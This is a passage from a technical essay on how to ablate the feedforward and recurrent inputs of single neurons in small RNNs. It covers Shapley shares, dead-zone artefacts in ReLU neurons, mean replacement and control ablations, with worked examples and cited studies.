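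The interaction also depends on the measure of damage. The mean logit margin is 2.26 in the intact network, 1.13 without A's feedforward input, 1.69 without its recurrent input and 0.56 without either. The separate losses are 1.13 and 0.56, which add up to the joint loss of 1.69, so the interaction is exactly zero.

### Dividing the loss

Because the separate losses don't add up to 31.25 points, neither can serve as an input's share of the total. One could instead cut the inputs one after the other and charge each with the extra loss it causes, but the answer then depends on the order:

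| Order of cutting | Charged to feedforward | Charged to recurrent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward first | 17.6 | 13.6 | 31.25 |
| Recurrent first | 19.9 | 11.4 | 31.25 |
| Average | 18.75 | 12.5 | 31.25 |

The average over all orders is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For two inputs it is

    feedforward share = 1/2 × [(intact − no feedforward) + (no recurrent − neither)]
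    recurrent share   = 1/2 × [(intact − no recurrent) + (no feedforward − neither)]

A's feedforward input therefore accounts for 18.75 points and its recurrent input for 12.5, a ratio of three to two. Both figures are exact because the wedge of errors is the same size whichever input is removed, so it does not affect the average.

*TopoSHAP* (2026) lists the four conditions that together determine this way of dividing the total. The shares must add up to the whole. Two members who make the same difference to every group must get the same share, and a member who never makes a difference must get nothing. If two games are added together, each member's shares in them must be added too. This last condition is useful for a network because accuracy is an average over sequences. A researcher can calculate the shares separately for sequences where the larger number comes first and those where it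 comes last, and the weighted average will match the shares for the whole test set.

Calculating the Shapley value takes many measurements when there are many elements. Kaufman and colleagues applied it to eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, which gives 256 combinations of intact and destroyed pairs. Laser experiments had covered only 31 of these, so they used a statistical model to predict the full set. For a neuron's two inputs, the calculation takes only the four runs already in the table, or eight if the researcher treats the self-connection as a third input.

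The shares should not replace the four scores, because very different interactions can produce the same shares. Each share is the input's own contribution plus half the interaction. For A's feedforward input, that is 19.9 − 1.1, or 18.75.

### When one input holds the other in check

The closest published experiment shows how much the separate losses can differ from the joint one. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a 19-neuron network that an evolutionary algorithm had built to play Space Invaders. The intact network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They cut each of its 51 connections and removed each neuron, one at a time, running 512 trials of 16 games for every lesion.

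Cutting the self-connection of neuron 0, the output neuron for the action "do nothing", did more damage than any other single cut. Yet removing neuron 0 entirely, with all eleven of its connections including that one, did no harm. One external input drives neuron 0, and the inhibitory self-connection limits its activity. When only the self-connection is cut, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the network stops playing. Cutting the external input as well removes this excess drive and restores the score. Cutting the external input alone is harmless, because the self-connection then has no drive to counteract.

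In an idealised case, the score is 1 when the network plays normally and 0 when it freezes. The intact network then scores 1, and it scores 0 without the self-connection, 1 without the external input and 1 without either. The interaction is +1. The Shapley value is one half for the self-connection and minus one half for the external input, and the two add up to zero, which is the loss from cutting both. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled combinations of cuts across the whole network and obtained estimates with the same signs. The self-connection had the highest value of any connection, and the external input had a large negative one.

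Neuron 0's recurrent input cancels a feedforward input that the network could do without. A researcher who had removed only the recurrent input would have wrongly concluded that the neuron uses its past to play the game. A large loss from one partial cut, with no loss from removing the whole neuron, is the sign of this kind of cancellation.

Neuron 0 in this network takes the largest of its weighted inputs, whereas neurons in AlgZoo's RNNs sum theirs, so its inputs interact before the activation function. The cancellation doesn't depend on this difference, since a positive and a negative term in an ordinary sum can also balance. But the pattern can also be spurious. If the code resolves ties to the first position, the hand-built network scores 82.4% without A's feedforward input and 87.5% without either input, so removing the second input appears to repair some of the damage.

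### The self-connection

A neuron's recurrent input combines its own past value with the past values of the other neurons. In the hand-built network, A's row of W_hh holds −1 from A itself and +1 from B. Cutting only the self-connection lowers accuracy to 94.9%, and cutting only the connection from B lowers it to 93.75%. These losses, 5.1 and 6.25 points, add up exactly to the 11.4 points lost by cutting the whole row, because A and B are never both active after the first number. A's own past value matters only when x_0 is positive, and B's only when x_0 is negative, so no sequence is affected by both cuts.

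Neuron 2 of the 432-parameter network, which depends only on recurrent input, shows more clearly why the two parts need separate cuts. Cutting its whole row removes all its input, so the result doesn't show how the neuron uses the past. By ARC's approximate formulas, neuron 2 adds its own previous value to that of neuron 4. Given the sequence 3, 2, 1, it takes the values 0, 3, 3. Without its self-connection, the values are 0, 3, 0, because the neuron receives the maximum but doesn't keep it. Without the connection from neuron 4, they are 0, 0, 0, because the maximum never arrives.

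Hawes and Nolan made a similar separation in their 512-neuron network, but for connectivity modes rather than neurons. A mode is a pattern of connections across the whole network. They obtained the modes by breaking W_hh into a sum of simple matrices and ranking these by strength. The two strongest modes track the agent's location. Removing either mode's self-connection reduced the reward to zero on trials without a visual cue, as did removing its inputs from the weaker modes. Removing the self-connection of the fourth or any later mode had no effect. The two strongest modes thus need both kinds of recurrent input. In Hawes and Nolan's explanation, the self-connection carries the location estimate forward and the weaker modes correct its errors.

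### The bias

In a network with biases, a neuron with both inputs cut outputs ReLU(b(i)) at every step. With a bias of 0.5, for example, the "neither" condition replaces the neuron's activity with a constant 0.5. This condition matches ordinary zero ablation only when the bias is zero or negative.

*Ablating neurons in an ensemble*, a tutorial for the neural simulation library Nengo, demonstrates the difference between removing neurons' input and silencing them in a group of 225 neurons that adds up its input over time. Setting the neurons' input weights to zero leaves them with background activity that doesn't respond to the input. To silence them, the code also sets their bias to −1000.

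It is better to leave the bias unchanged in all four conditions. The feedforward and recurrent shares then add up to the loss from cutting both inputs, and a fifth run with the neuron's output set to zero shows how much the bias contributed. PyTorch's standard RNN layer stores two bias vectors, one beside each weight matrix, but only their sum affects the network. Deleting one of them along with the adjacent matrix therefore removes an arbitrary part of the bias.

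A similar problem can arise without a bias. If an input's mean is far from zero, cutting the input both removes information and shifts the neuron's typical pre-activation. Replacing the input with its mean at each step avoids the shift.

### Which steps to cut

An input cut at an early step also changes what the other neurons receive later. In the hand-built network, part of the loss from A's feedforward cut comes about in this way, as a comparison with cuts at the last step only makes clear:

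| Condition | Cut at both steps | Cut at step 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| No feedforward input to A | 82.4% | 88.6% |
| No recurrent input to A | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Neither | 68.75% | 75% |

At step 1, the two inputs are equally important, as expected of a neuron that compares two numbers. Cutting either one alone lowers performance by 11.4 points and cutting both lowers it by 25, so each has a Shapley value of 12.5 points. The recurrent value is the same in both columns because there is no recurrent input to cut at step 0. The feedforward value rises from 12.5 to 18.75 points when the cut includes step 0. The additional 6.25 points come from A no longer storing a positive first number, which B needs at the next step, rather than from A's comparison.

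So the three-to-two ratio doesn't mean that A relies more on the present than on the past, because the feedforward cut at step 0 removes what will be the past by step 1. To compare the neuron's use of the current item with its use of memory, a researcher should make both cuts at the same single step and repeat this for each step.

In longer sequences, the indirect effects can change what other neurons compute. Cutting the recurrent input of neuron 4 in the 432-parameter network at every step stops it from subtracting the maximum so far from each new number. It instead takes the full value of each positive number, and neuron 2 keeps adding these values up. After 3, 2, 1, the two neurons together hold the running total, 6, instead of the maximum, 3. Neuron 2's values are wrong from the third number on, even though all the connections into it are intact.

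### Related experiments

No published study appears to have taken a trained RNN and separately cut all the feedforward input and all the recurrent input of single hidden neurons. Most lesion studies cut more than that or sort the connections differently. In *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, a lesion sets a node's incoming and outgoing connections to zero together, so their effects can't be separated. The study also measures a lesion's effect on the activity of one target node at a time, which would be useful for partial cuts. Measuring how a cut changes the neuron's own activity would show whether the input matters to that neuron, even when the network's final answer is unaffected.

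*Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs* describes deleting units and connections in the same trained RNN. The researchers deleted a unit by removing all its incoming and outgoing connections in the recurrent matrix. They deleted connections by removing one of four classes entirely, such as all those from inhibitory to excitatory units. *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks* uses the same classes. Removing a whole class shows which kind of connection a network needs, but it alters the recurrent input of many neurons at once.

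Neuroscientists make a similar cut to recurrent input in layer 4 of the sensory cortex, where neurons receive feedforward input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, and recurrent input from their neighbours. *Local and thalamic origins of correlated ongoing and sensory-evoked cortical activities* describes experiments in mice whose inhibitory neurons had been genetically modified to respond to blue light. Shining this light on the cortex activated those neurons, which silenced the excitatory ones. Layer 4 firing fell from 0.4 to 0.002 spikes per whisker stimulus, and the researchers could then record a cortical cell's thalamic input alone. *Binocular matching of thalamocortical and intracortical circuits in the mouse visual cortex* reports the same approach in the visual cortex. According to earlier work it cites, the thalamic input determines which orientations a layer 4 cell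 responds to, and the local circuit amplifies the response.

The method isolates one cell's input by silencing the whole neighbourhood, so it can't show how losing only that cell's recurrent input would affect behaviour. In the hand-built network, the equivalent is setting all of W_hh to zero, which reduces accuracy to 75%, whereas zeroing only A's row leaves it at 88.6%.

The two inputs can also be compared without removing either. *Motion detection based on recurrent network dynamics* compares each hidden unit's direct weights from the input with its indirect weights, the average weights that reach it through other hidden units. For one unit, the two patterns had the same shape, but the indirect one was shifted by half a degree of visual angle. Recurrent input arrives one time step late, and a spatial shift combined with a delay can make a unit selective for the direction of motion. This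 suggests the hypothesis that the recurrent input makes the unit direction-selective, which could be tested by removing that input.

The nearest thing to a recurrent cut in a network with many tasks is an experiment on groups of neurons. Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023), in *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, trained 256 spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses, on twelve tasks. They sorted the neurons into clusters by how active each was in each task, then tested every cluster in two ways. To lesion a cluster, they set its outgoing weights to zero. To isolate it, they set all its inputs from other clusters to zero and left only its own outgoing weights active. An isolated cluster still received the external signals and the recurrent input from its own members. (Neurons in this network have no self-connections.)

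Lesioning Cluster 1 caused the largest change on every task but one, and the cluster also did satisfactorily in isolation compared with the rest. Lesioning tests whether the network can perform a task without the cluster, while isolation tests how well the cluster performs alone. But isolation removes both the other clusters' input to the cluster and their input to the output layer, so a poor score may be due to either loss. In the hand-built network, isolating A in this way is the same as removing B, and accuracy falls to 68.75%. Cutting only the connection from B to A, so that B still reaches the output, leaves accuracy at 93.75%.

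## How a ReLU neuron's silence distorts the result

Cutting one input of a ReLU neuron can silence the whole neuron. If the remaining input never lifts the pre-activation above zero, the neuron outputs zero on every sequence, so the partial cut has the same effect as removing the neuron. The resulting drop in network performance, called a dead-zone artefact, reflects the loss of the whole neuron and may have little to do with the information in the missing input.

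Similar problems arise if the neuron was already silent before the cut, or if the cut removes the inhibition that was keeping it silent.

### Silent already, silent after the cut, or newly active

If a neuron is already silent on the test inputs, zeroing its activity changes nothing, whatever it does on other inputs. Neuron 4 of the 432-parameter network, for example, is active only when a number sets a new maximum. If every test sequence began with its largest number, zeroing this neuron from the second step onwards would have no effect. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the test inputs in a classification network, where between 51% and 79% of the neurons in one layer were silent for every example of some classes but active for other classes.

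Partial silence also lowers the average damage. If a neuron is active at a given step on a tenth of sequences, zeroing it at that step can affect only those sequences. The average damage over all sequences is then a tenth of the average over the sequences where the neuron was active, so it helps to report both figures.

A neuron that falls silent because of the cut is harder to notice, since the network does get worse. Neuron 4 receives excitation from the current number and inhibition from the past. Removing its feedforward input leaves only the inhibition, so it can never become active.

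The opposite happens when the researcher cuts the inhibition. The neuron becomes active on sequences where it used to be silent, and it sends signals that its target neurons would not normally receive. Removing a whole neuron can have the same effect on the neurons it inhibited. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an example in the hippocampus. Trouche and colleagues tagged the 6% of pyramidal cells in area CA1 that had been active while an animal was in a place paired with cocaine. When they inhibited those cells, the animals lost their preference for the place, but a separate group of previously quiet cells also became active, so the intervention changed more than the tagged cells' activity.

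### How training produces dead neurons

Some ReLU neurons are silent on every input because of how training works. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. For neuron i's input weight, the gradient is

    gradient of W_hi(i) = sum over sequences and steps of e_t(i) × D_t(i) × x_t

Here e_t(i) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's activity at step t, and D_t(i) is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is silent. The gradients for the neuron's bias and its row of W_hh contain the same factor D_t(i). The gradients for its outgoing weights contain its activity as a factor, which is also zero when the neuron is silent. So if the neuron is silent at every step of every training sequence, the gradients for all its weights are zero, and researchers call the neuron dead.

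Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, counted dead neurons while training an image classifier. The number jumped early in training, and few of the neurons recovered. The researchers argue that random variation in the updates can silence an active neuron, but a silent neuron no longer gets the updates that might reactivate it. In support of this, they found that far fewer neurons died when they trained small networks with random noise that also moved the weights of dead neurons. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger regularisation all increased the number of dead neurons.

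A neuron can also be dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out how often this happens in networks that learn to rewrite another model's activity as a combination of a few features. They split the pre-activation into two parts:

    w · x = w · μ          (shift, the same for every input)
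          + w · (x - μ)    (signal, varies with the input)

If a neuron has weights w and its inputs x have mean μ, the mean shifts the weighted sum w·x by w·μ. When this shift is far below zero, no input can activate the neuron, and it is dead. With random starting weights, the expected share of dead neurons is Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of the inputs' standard deviations. C depends only on the number of test inputs and is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. The formula gives almost no dead neurons at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 42% at γ = 20. Subtracting the mean from the inputs removes the shift.

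Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, shows that the same ratio, which he calls the offset, also affects how many neurons are alive after training. In agents learning the video game Pong, 3 to 6 of the 64 neurons in one layer survived. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, the offset fell from a range of 23 to 33 to about 0.7, and 59 to 63 neurons survived. The subtraction also changed the overall size of the inputs, so the offset may not fully explain the improvement. Norton found the same relationship in a trained layer fed by a fixed random recurrent network, with a rank correlation of −0.908 between the offset and the number of live neurons.

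Large training steps are another likely cause. Under Adam, a common training algorithm, one update changes each weight by at most about the learning rate. If all the changes push the same way, the pre-activation moves by roughly the learning rate times the number of inputs. In Norton's agents for another game, Breakout, a layer with 3,136 inputs per neuron lost a median of 75% of its neurons, and a layer with 64 inputs per neuron lost 27%. Norton notes that another theory predicts the same order. Neurons in the 432-parameter network have only 17 incoming weights each, so one update should rarely move their pre-activations far.

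A dead neuron can become active again. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) adds a penalty that acts directly on the weight matrices and can rotate a dead neuron's weights until it reactivates, though this is not guaranteed. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) points out that changes in earlier layers can also revive a neuron by changing its inputs. The same can happen in an RNN, where the recurrent input comes from neurons that are still learning. The 2024 paper also found that few neurons in its language model switched off during the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest. The deaths in the image classifier came early, so the timing seems to vary between networks.

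The AlgZoo networks have no biases and their inputs take both signs, so any neuron with a nonzero input weight is active after the first number on half of all sequences. Such a neuron can't be dead, but it may be silent at later steps. Neuron 2, whose input weight is roughly zero, is silent after the first number on every sequence but becomes active later. The researcher should therefore check for silence at each step.

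### A lost offset

A partial cut can produce an artefact even in a healthy neuron. Consider one whose activity is

    h = ReLU(x + r - 2)

The feedforward input x is uniform between 0 and 1, the recurrent input r is uniform between 1.5 and 2.5 and independent of x, and the bias is −2. Both inputs vary by the same amount, so neither carries more information into the neuron than the other. The results of cutting them follow from the equation:

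| Condition | Range of pre-activation | Output | Share of inputs on which active | Mean squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −0.5 to 1.5 | ReLU(x + r − 2) | 87.5% | 0 |
| r set to zero | −2 to −1 | 0 | 0% | 0.41 |
| x set to zero | −0.5 to 0.5 | ReLU(r − 2) | 50% | 0.24 |
| r set to its mean, 2 | 0 to 1 | x | 100% | 0.07 |
| x set to its mean, 0.5 | 0 to 1 | r − 1.5 | 100% | 0.07 |
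| Neuron removed | n/a | 0 | 0% | 0.41 |

Zeroing r does exactly the same damage as removing the neuron, because the pre-activation can't rise above −1 without it. Most of that damage comes from losing the constant 2 that offsets the bias. With r held at 2, the neuron passes x through unchanged, and the feedforward and recurrent cuts do equal damage. A researcher who only zeroed the inputs would therefore wrongly conclude that the neuron depends mainly on recurrence.

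The researcher can also restore the offset by adding the mean of the missing input to the bias. For example, setting r to zero and changing the bias from −2 to 0 gives the same output as holding r at 2. This is convenient when the code can edit weights but can't replace an input during a run. If the mean differs between steps, the bias has to differ too.

Recurrent cuts are especially prone to this problem in ReLU networks. The hidden activities are never negative, so their averages are usually above zero and, multiplied by the recurrent weights, act like an extra bias. The feedforward input of an AlgZoo network averages zero. Zeroing each input in turn is therefore an unequal comparison, since the recurrent cut usually removes an offset and the feedforward cut doesn't.

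*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns of the same mistake in language models, where zeroing a direction that serves as an implicit bias can make it look informative.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations in the language model LLaMA2-7B are thousands of times larger than the typical one but stay almost constant. The largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Setting four of them to zero reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. Accuracy therefore depended on the constant values and hardly at all on their variation. These activations are not outputs of ReLU neurons, so the drop isn't a dead-zone artefact, but both can lead to mistaking an offset for information.

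Neuroscientists distinguish between permissive and instructive brain regions for a similar reason. A permissive region supplies steady drive that another region needs to function, while an instructive region supplies information for the task. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) cites a songbird study in which silencing one forebrain region disrupted singing by disturbing a second region. The song recovered once the second region had adjusted its activity. That adjustment resembles restoring the offset through the bias, except that the experimenters had to wait for the brain to make it.

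Quintana and colleagues silenced the mouse visual cortex on some trials, then throughout whole sessions, then on some trials again. The mice's ability to detect faint stimuli recovered during continuous silencing, but the deficit returned with intermittent silencing. They concluded that the visual cortex normally contributes information, and that the mice could switch to another circuit without it. An RNN with fixed weights can't relearn during the test, so a constant replacement gives a more direct answer.

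Replacing a whole component's output with its mean can do more damage than replacing it with zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found the mean significantly more damaging for feature maps in image classifiers. In the worked example, the mean replaces only one input to a neuron, but the researcher still has to check how it affects the neuron's activity.

### Neurons 2, 4 and 7

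The subcircuit that ARC found in the 432-parameter network shows all these effects in a trained model. The idealised calculations below round ARC's approximate weights to whole numbers, leave out the weak connections from the other neurons and assume standard Gaussian inputs.

Let x be the tenth and last number, and let M be the largest of the nine before it, or zero if they are all negative. At the last step, neuron 2 holds M, neuron 4 holds ReLU(x − M) and neuron 7 holds ReLU(M − x). The following table gives the effect of cutting one input to neuron 4 or neuron 7 at every step:

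| Neuron | Condition | Final activity | Share of sequences on which active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Intact | ReLU(x − M) | 10% |
| 4 | No feedforward input | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | No recurrent input | ReLU(x) | 50% |
| 7 | Intact | ReLU(M − x) | 90% |
| 7 | No feedforward input | M | 99.8% |
| 7 | No recurrent input | ReLU(−x) | 50% |

Neuron 4 is active on very slightly under 10% of sequences, because each of the ten numbers is equally likely to be the largest and all ten may be negative. The feedforward cut silences the neuron, so the result must be identical to removing it. The recurrent cut makes it active on every positive number, and its average activity at the last step rises from 0.05 to 0.40.

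The recurrent cut also makes neuron 2 hold a running sum of the positive numbers instead of the maximum, as it did for the sequence 3, 2, 1. A standard Gaussian number adds 0.40 to that sum on average, so after nine numbers neuron 2 holds about 3.6, compared with about 1.5 normally. Neuron 7 then compares x with this sum and is silent on about 3% of sequences instead of 10%. If the researcher cuts neuron 4's recurrent input at the last step only, neuron 2 still holds the correct maximum and neuron 7 is unaffected.

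Cutting neuron 7's own recurrent input has the opposite effect, raising the share of sequences on which it is silent from 10% to 50%. The added sequences are those where x is positive but below M. Silence in neuron 7 then means only that the last number is positive, whereas in the intact network it means that the last number is a new maximum. When the last number is the second largest, it is nearly always positive and below M, so the cut silences neuron 7 on almost all the sequences whose correct answer is the last position.

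Mean replacement shows more clearly than zeroing how neuron 4 depends on the past. The neuron's recurrent input at the last step is −M, which averages about −1.49. Holding the input at that mean turns the neuron into ReLU(x − 1.49), which is active on 7% of sequences, close to the normal 10%. When the input is replaced at every step with that step's own mean, neuron 2 ends at about 1.1 on average, much nearer to its normal 1.5 than the 3.6 after zeroing. With a fixed threshold, however, neuron 4 misses about half of the new maxima at the last step. Restoring the average offset removes most of the excess activity, but the remaining errors show that neuron 4 depends on the actual value of M.

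Replacing the input with its mean does not fix the feedforward cut, because the mean of x is already zero and the neuron still falls silent. Resampling avoids this by taking either x or M at the last step from another sequence. Because x and M are independent, neuron 4 stays active on 10% of sequences in both cases. It still responds to 53% of the real new maxima when M is resampled, but only 18% when x is resampled. On this measure, neuron 4 uses both inputs and depends more on x, the current number. Zeroing could not have supported this comparison, because zeroing x silenced the neuron and zeroing M made it five times as active.

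### Checks for a dead-zone artefact

Each neuron's activity at each step is easy to record before and after the cut, but comparing only the share of sequences on which it is active can miss changes. In the hand-built two-neuron network, neuron A is active after the second number on 50% of sequences, with or without its recurrent input. However, the cut silences A on 12.5% of all sequences and makes it active on another 12.5%. Counting the sequences in each combination of active or silent, before and after the cut, shows both changes.

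A histogram of the pre-activations shows how far the neuron is from its threshold. In the worked example, zeroing r moves the whole histogram below −1, so no value of x could have made the neuron active. If the histogram lies just below zero, a slightly different test set might give a different answer. It is better to draw one histogram per step, since pooling the steps can hide a neuron that is silent only at the end.

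The number of active neurons also depends on how "active" is defined. Norton used two rules, one requiring a positive pre-activation on at least 1% of inputs and the other an average output above 0.01. In the Pong agents with the average screen subtracted, the first rule gave 59 to 63 active neurons and the second gave 38 to 53. For a sixteen-neuron network, it is simpler to report each neuron's average activity and the share of sequences on which it is active than to choose a cut-off.

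The researcher should then compare the partial cut with a full knockout at the same steps. If the cut has silenced the neuron completely, the two runs give identical logits on every sequence. Equal accuracies are weaker evidence. The comparison is most useful alongside a third run that restores the missing input's mean:

| Full knockout | Partial cut to zero | Mean of the input restored | Likely explanation |
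|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | No damage | No damage | The neuron is silent on these inputs, or the network doesn't use it |
| Damage | Identical logits | Little damage | The cut removed an offset and silenced the neuron |
| Damage | Identical logits | Similar damage | The neuron needs the input's variation, or the mean still leaves it silent |
| Little damage | More damage | Little damage | The cut removed inhibition and made the neuron overactive |

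The activity counts distinguish between the two explanations in the third row. If the neuron is still silent with the mean restored, the next step is to resample the input. In a network with several outputs or tasks, each output or task may need its own comparison.

Norton also tested whether the neurons he counted as live were the ones his agents used. He zeroed the live neurons and checked whether the score collapsed, then zeroed the dead ones and checked whether it hardly changed. The test passed in the first Breakout experiments but failed in three others. A neuron can be active without mattering, and one below a cut-off may still matter on a few inputs.

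### Other activation functions

Replacing ReLU with a smoother function removes the flat dead zone, but a lost offset can still distort the comparison. The next table shows the neuron's output in the worked example for four activation functions as x goes from 0 to 1.

| Activation function | Output with r set to zero | Output with r set to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 throughout | 0 to 1 |
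| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.05 below zero | −0.10 to −0.05 | 0 to 1 |
| Softplus | 0.13 to 0.31 | 0.69 to 1.31 |
| tanh | −0.96 to −0.76 | 0 to 0.76 |

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. All the information about x therefore survives the cut, but the signal is only a twentieth of its normal size, and the rest of the network may not be able to use it. Softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is a smooth version of ReLU. After the cut, its output varies by about 0.19 instead of 0.62. Softplus output is always above zero, so a full knockout sets the neuron to a value it never reaches in normal use and no longer matches a silent neuron.

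With tanh, the cut pushes the neuron towards −1, where the function is nearly flat. The neuron responds weakly to x but sends a strong negative signal to the rest of the network. A partial cut can therefore resemble holding the neuron at −1, which may do more damage than setting it to zero.

The test for inactivity also has to change with the activation function. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses outputs near zero for ReLU, outputs near −1 or 1 for tanh, and outputs small relative to the batch for leaky ReLU and Swish, another smooth function. With any activation function, the researcher can also check the slope at each pre-activation. A slope near zero means the neuron barely responds to small changes in its input.

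The choice of activation function also affects the solution the network learns. In Saha and colleagues' multitask RNNs, removing the neurons most associated with each of two tasks produced a double dissociation in softplus networks, which scored 0.59 on the study's index, compared with 0.00 for tanh networks. Retraining a ReLU network with another activation function to avoid dead zones would therefore produce a different network, whose neurons might not correspond to the original ones.

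### When silence is a real finding

Neuron 4 outputs zero at the last step on 90% of sequences. This silence is part of its function, because it indicates that the last number has not set a new maximum. A neuron's silence may also be useful when the network has to ignore something.

Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained RNNs to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue, and fitted a small circuit to each network's activity. In the ReLU networks, the part of the circuit that represented the cue inhibited the part that represented the irrelevant stimulus. The tanh networks instead pushed the irrelevant part to the top of its range, where further input had almost no effect.

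If a researcher cut the inhibition in one of these ReLU networks, neurons for the irrelevant stimulus would become active and could influence the answer. Any resulting damage would be evidence of what the inhibition does. It should be greatest on trials where motion and colour point to different answers, which a researcher could test. In a related test, Tolmachev and Engel left the networks intact and made the stimuli stronger than any in training. The ReLU networks became sensitive to the irrelevant stimulus, as expected if a strong enough input can overcome the inhibition. The fitted circuits accounted for between 71% and 81% of the variation in the ReLU networks' activity, so they describe it well but incompletely.

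Silence may also carry information in the 432-parameter network. A commenter on ARC's post found that when the largest number comes before the second largest, the comparator neurons fall silent in a different pattern for each distance between the two. When the second largest comes first, the arrival of the largest silences all the comparators. If the network uses these patterns to find the position, activating one of those neurons at the wrong time would do damage even if it is usually silent then.

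A partial cut that silences a neuron can also be informative if the researcher describes the result correctly. In the worked example, the neuron can't be active without recurrent input, but a constant in place of that input works almost as well, so the result doesn't show that the neuron depends mainly on information from the past. Damage supports a claim about information only if it persists when the replacement input keeps the neuron within its normal range of activity. Neuron 4 passes this test for both of its inputs. When either input is taken from another sequence, the neuron is active as often as before, but often on the wrong sequences.

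## Control ablations

An ablation can keep a neuron within its normal range and still damage the network for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Perhaps removing any neuron would have done as much harm, or perhaps the network fails whenever its hidden state changes by that much. A control ablation tests an explanation of this kind by making a similar change where the hypothesis predicts little or no damage. Different controls rule out different explanations:

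| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Remove random neurons | Losing any neuron does this much damage |
| Remove neurons with similar activity, variance or outgoing weight | Losing any equally strong signal does this much damage |
| Remove neurons the hypothesis calls irrelevant | The damage has nothing to do with the proposed circuit |
| Disturb the neuron equally but keep its information | The network fails after any change of this size |
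| Test a task that should be spared | The ablation harms everything the network does |
| Put the removed signal back | The ablation broke something else as well |

### Random and matched neurons

Ablating random units can reproduce much of an apparently specific effect. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied mean ablation to the 1% of a language model's units most associated with a grammatical rule, and accuracy fell by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so only about a quarter of the drop depended on the choice of units.

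A random ablation can also remove something essential. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compares removing a model's attention layers with removing six random layers. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, was 625 without the attention layers but averaged 41,154 over the random removals, some of which included critical early layers. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) zeroed the neurons that respond most to particular Python constructs, and used 200 random sets of the same size as controls. The damage from the random sets also had a long tail, so Wilam compared each construct with the random average and counted how many exceeded it (14 of 16 at the end of training). Plotting every random result is safer than reporting only a mean and standard deviation.

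An earlier RNN study, *Ensemble perspective for understanding temporal credit assignment* (Zou, Li and Huang, 2022), made the comparison with connections instead of neurons. It trained a 100-neuron ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits from their 784 pixels, read one at a time. For each recurrent connection, the method learns the probability that the connection is absent, and the mean and variance of its weight if present. Connections were classed as very important if they were certain to be present and had a definite, nonzero weight. Only about 1% qualified, but removing them could reduce accuracy to chance. Removing equally many random connections had a negligible effect. Both results are averages over five training runs.

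The damage therefore doesn't come merely from losing 1% of the connections. But Zou and colleagues drew the random connections from the whole network without matching their weights, so part of the difference may reflect the size of the weights removed. The important connections may also be mostly self-connections. A 100-neuron network has 10,000 recurrent connections, and 100 of them, exactly 1%, are self-connections. In the trained network, these were almost certain to be present, and their weights had almost no variance and clearly visible means, so they nearly meet the definition of "very important". If the two sets largely coincide, the result shows mainly that neurons need their own past values. Removing 100 equally large connections between different neurons would test this.

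Matching neurons is hard because rescaling a neuron changes its activity, variance and outgoing weights without affecting the network's answers. Two neurons may match on one of these measures only because of how training scaled them. Rescaling every neuron first, so that its activity has a standard deviation of 1 over the test sequences, makes the outgoing weights comparable. The researcher can also match the share of sequences on which each neuron is active, which rescaling doesn't affect.

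To compare neurons with matched activity, Hawes and Nolan took the 16 neurons in their 512-neuron network whose activity correlated most strongly with location. They zeroed either eight with high displacement scores or eight with low ones. A neuron's displacement score is how far its removal shifts the place where the agent is most likely to stop. Neurons with similar activity could differ markedly in their effect on behaviour, so the strength of a neuron's location signal did not explain its influence. Some difference between the groups was expected because the score comes from ablation, but they measured the scores in separate simulations at constant speed.

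### Neurons that should not matter

Choosing irrelevant neurons by their activity can fail badly. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging to find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, and for mathematics. For theory of mind, they compared each unit's activity on stories about false beliefs with its activity on stories about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They ranked the units by a t-value, which is high when a unit is reliably more active in the first condition than in the second.

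They then zeroed the top 1%, the bottom 1% or a random 1% of units, drawing the random set 15 times per model. The experiments covered 11 language models and 5 vision-language models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. These models are transformers, so they have no recurrent hidden state, and they are far larger than the AlgZoo networks.

Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of mathematics questions, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top or random units. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, the units chosen for mathematics mattered more than the units chosen for theory of mind.

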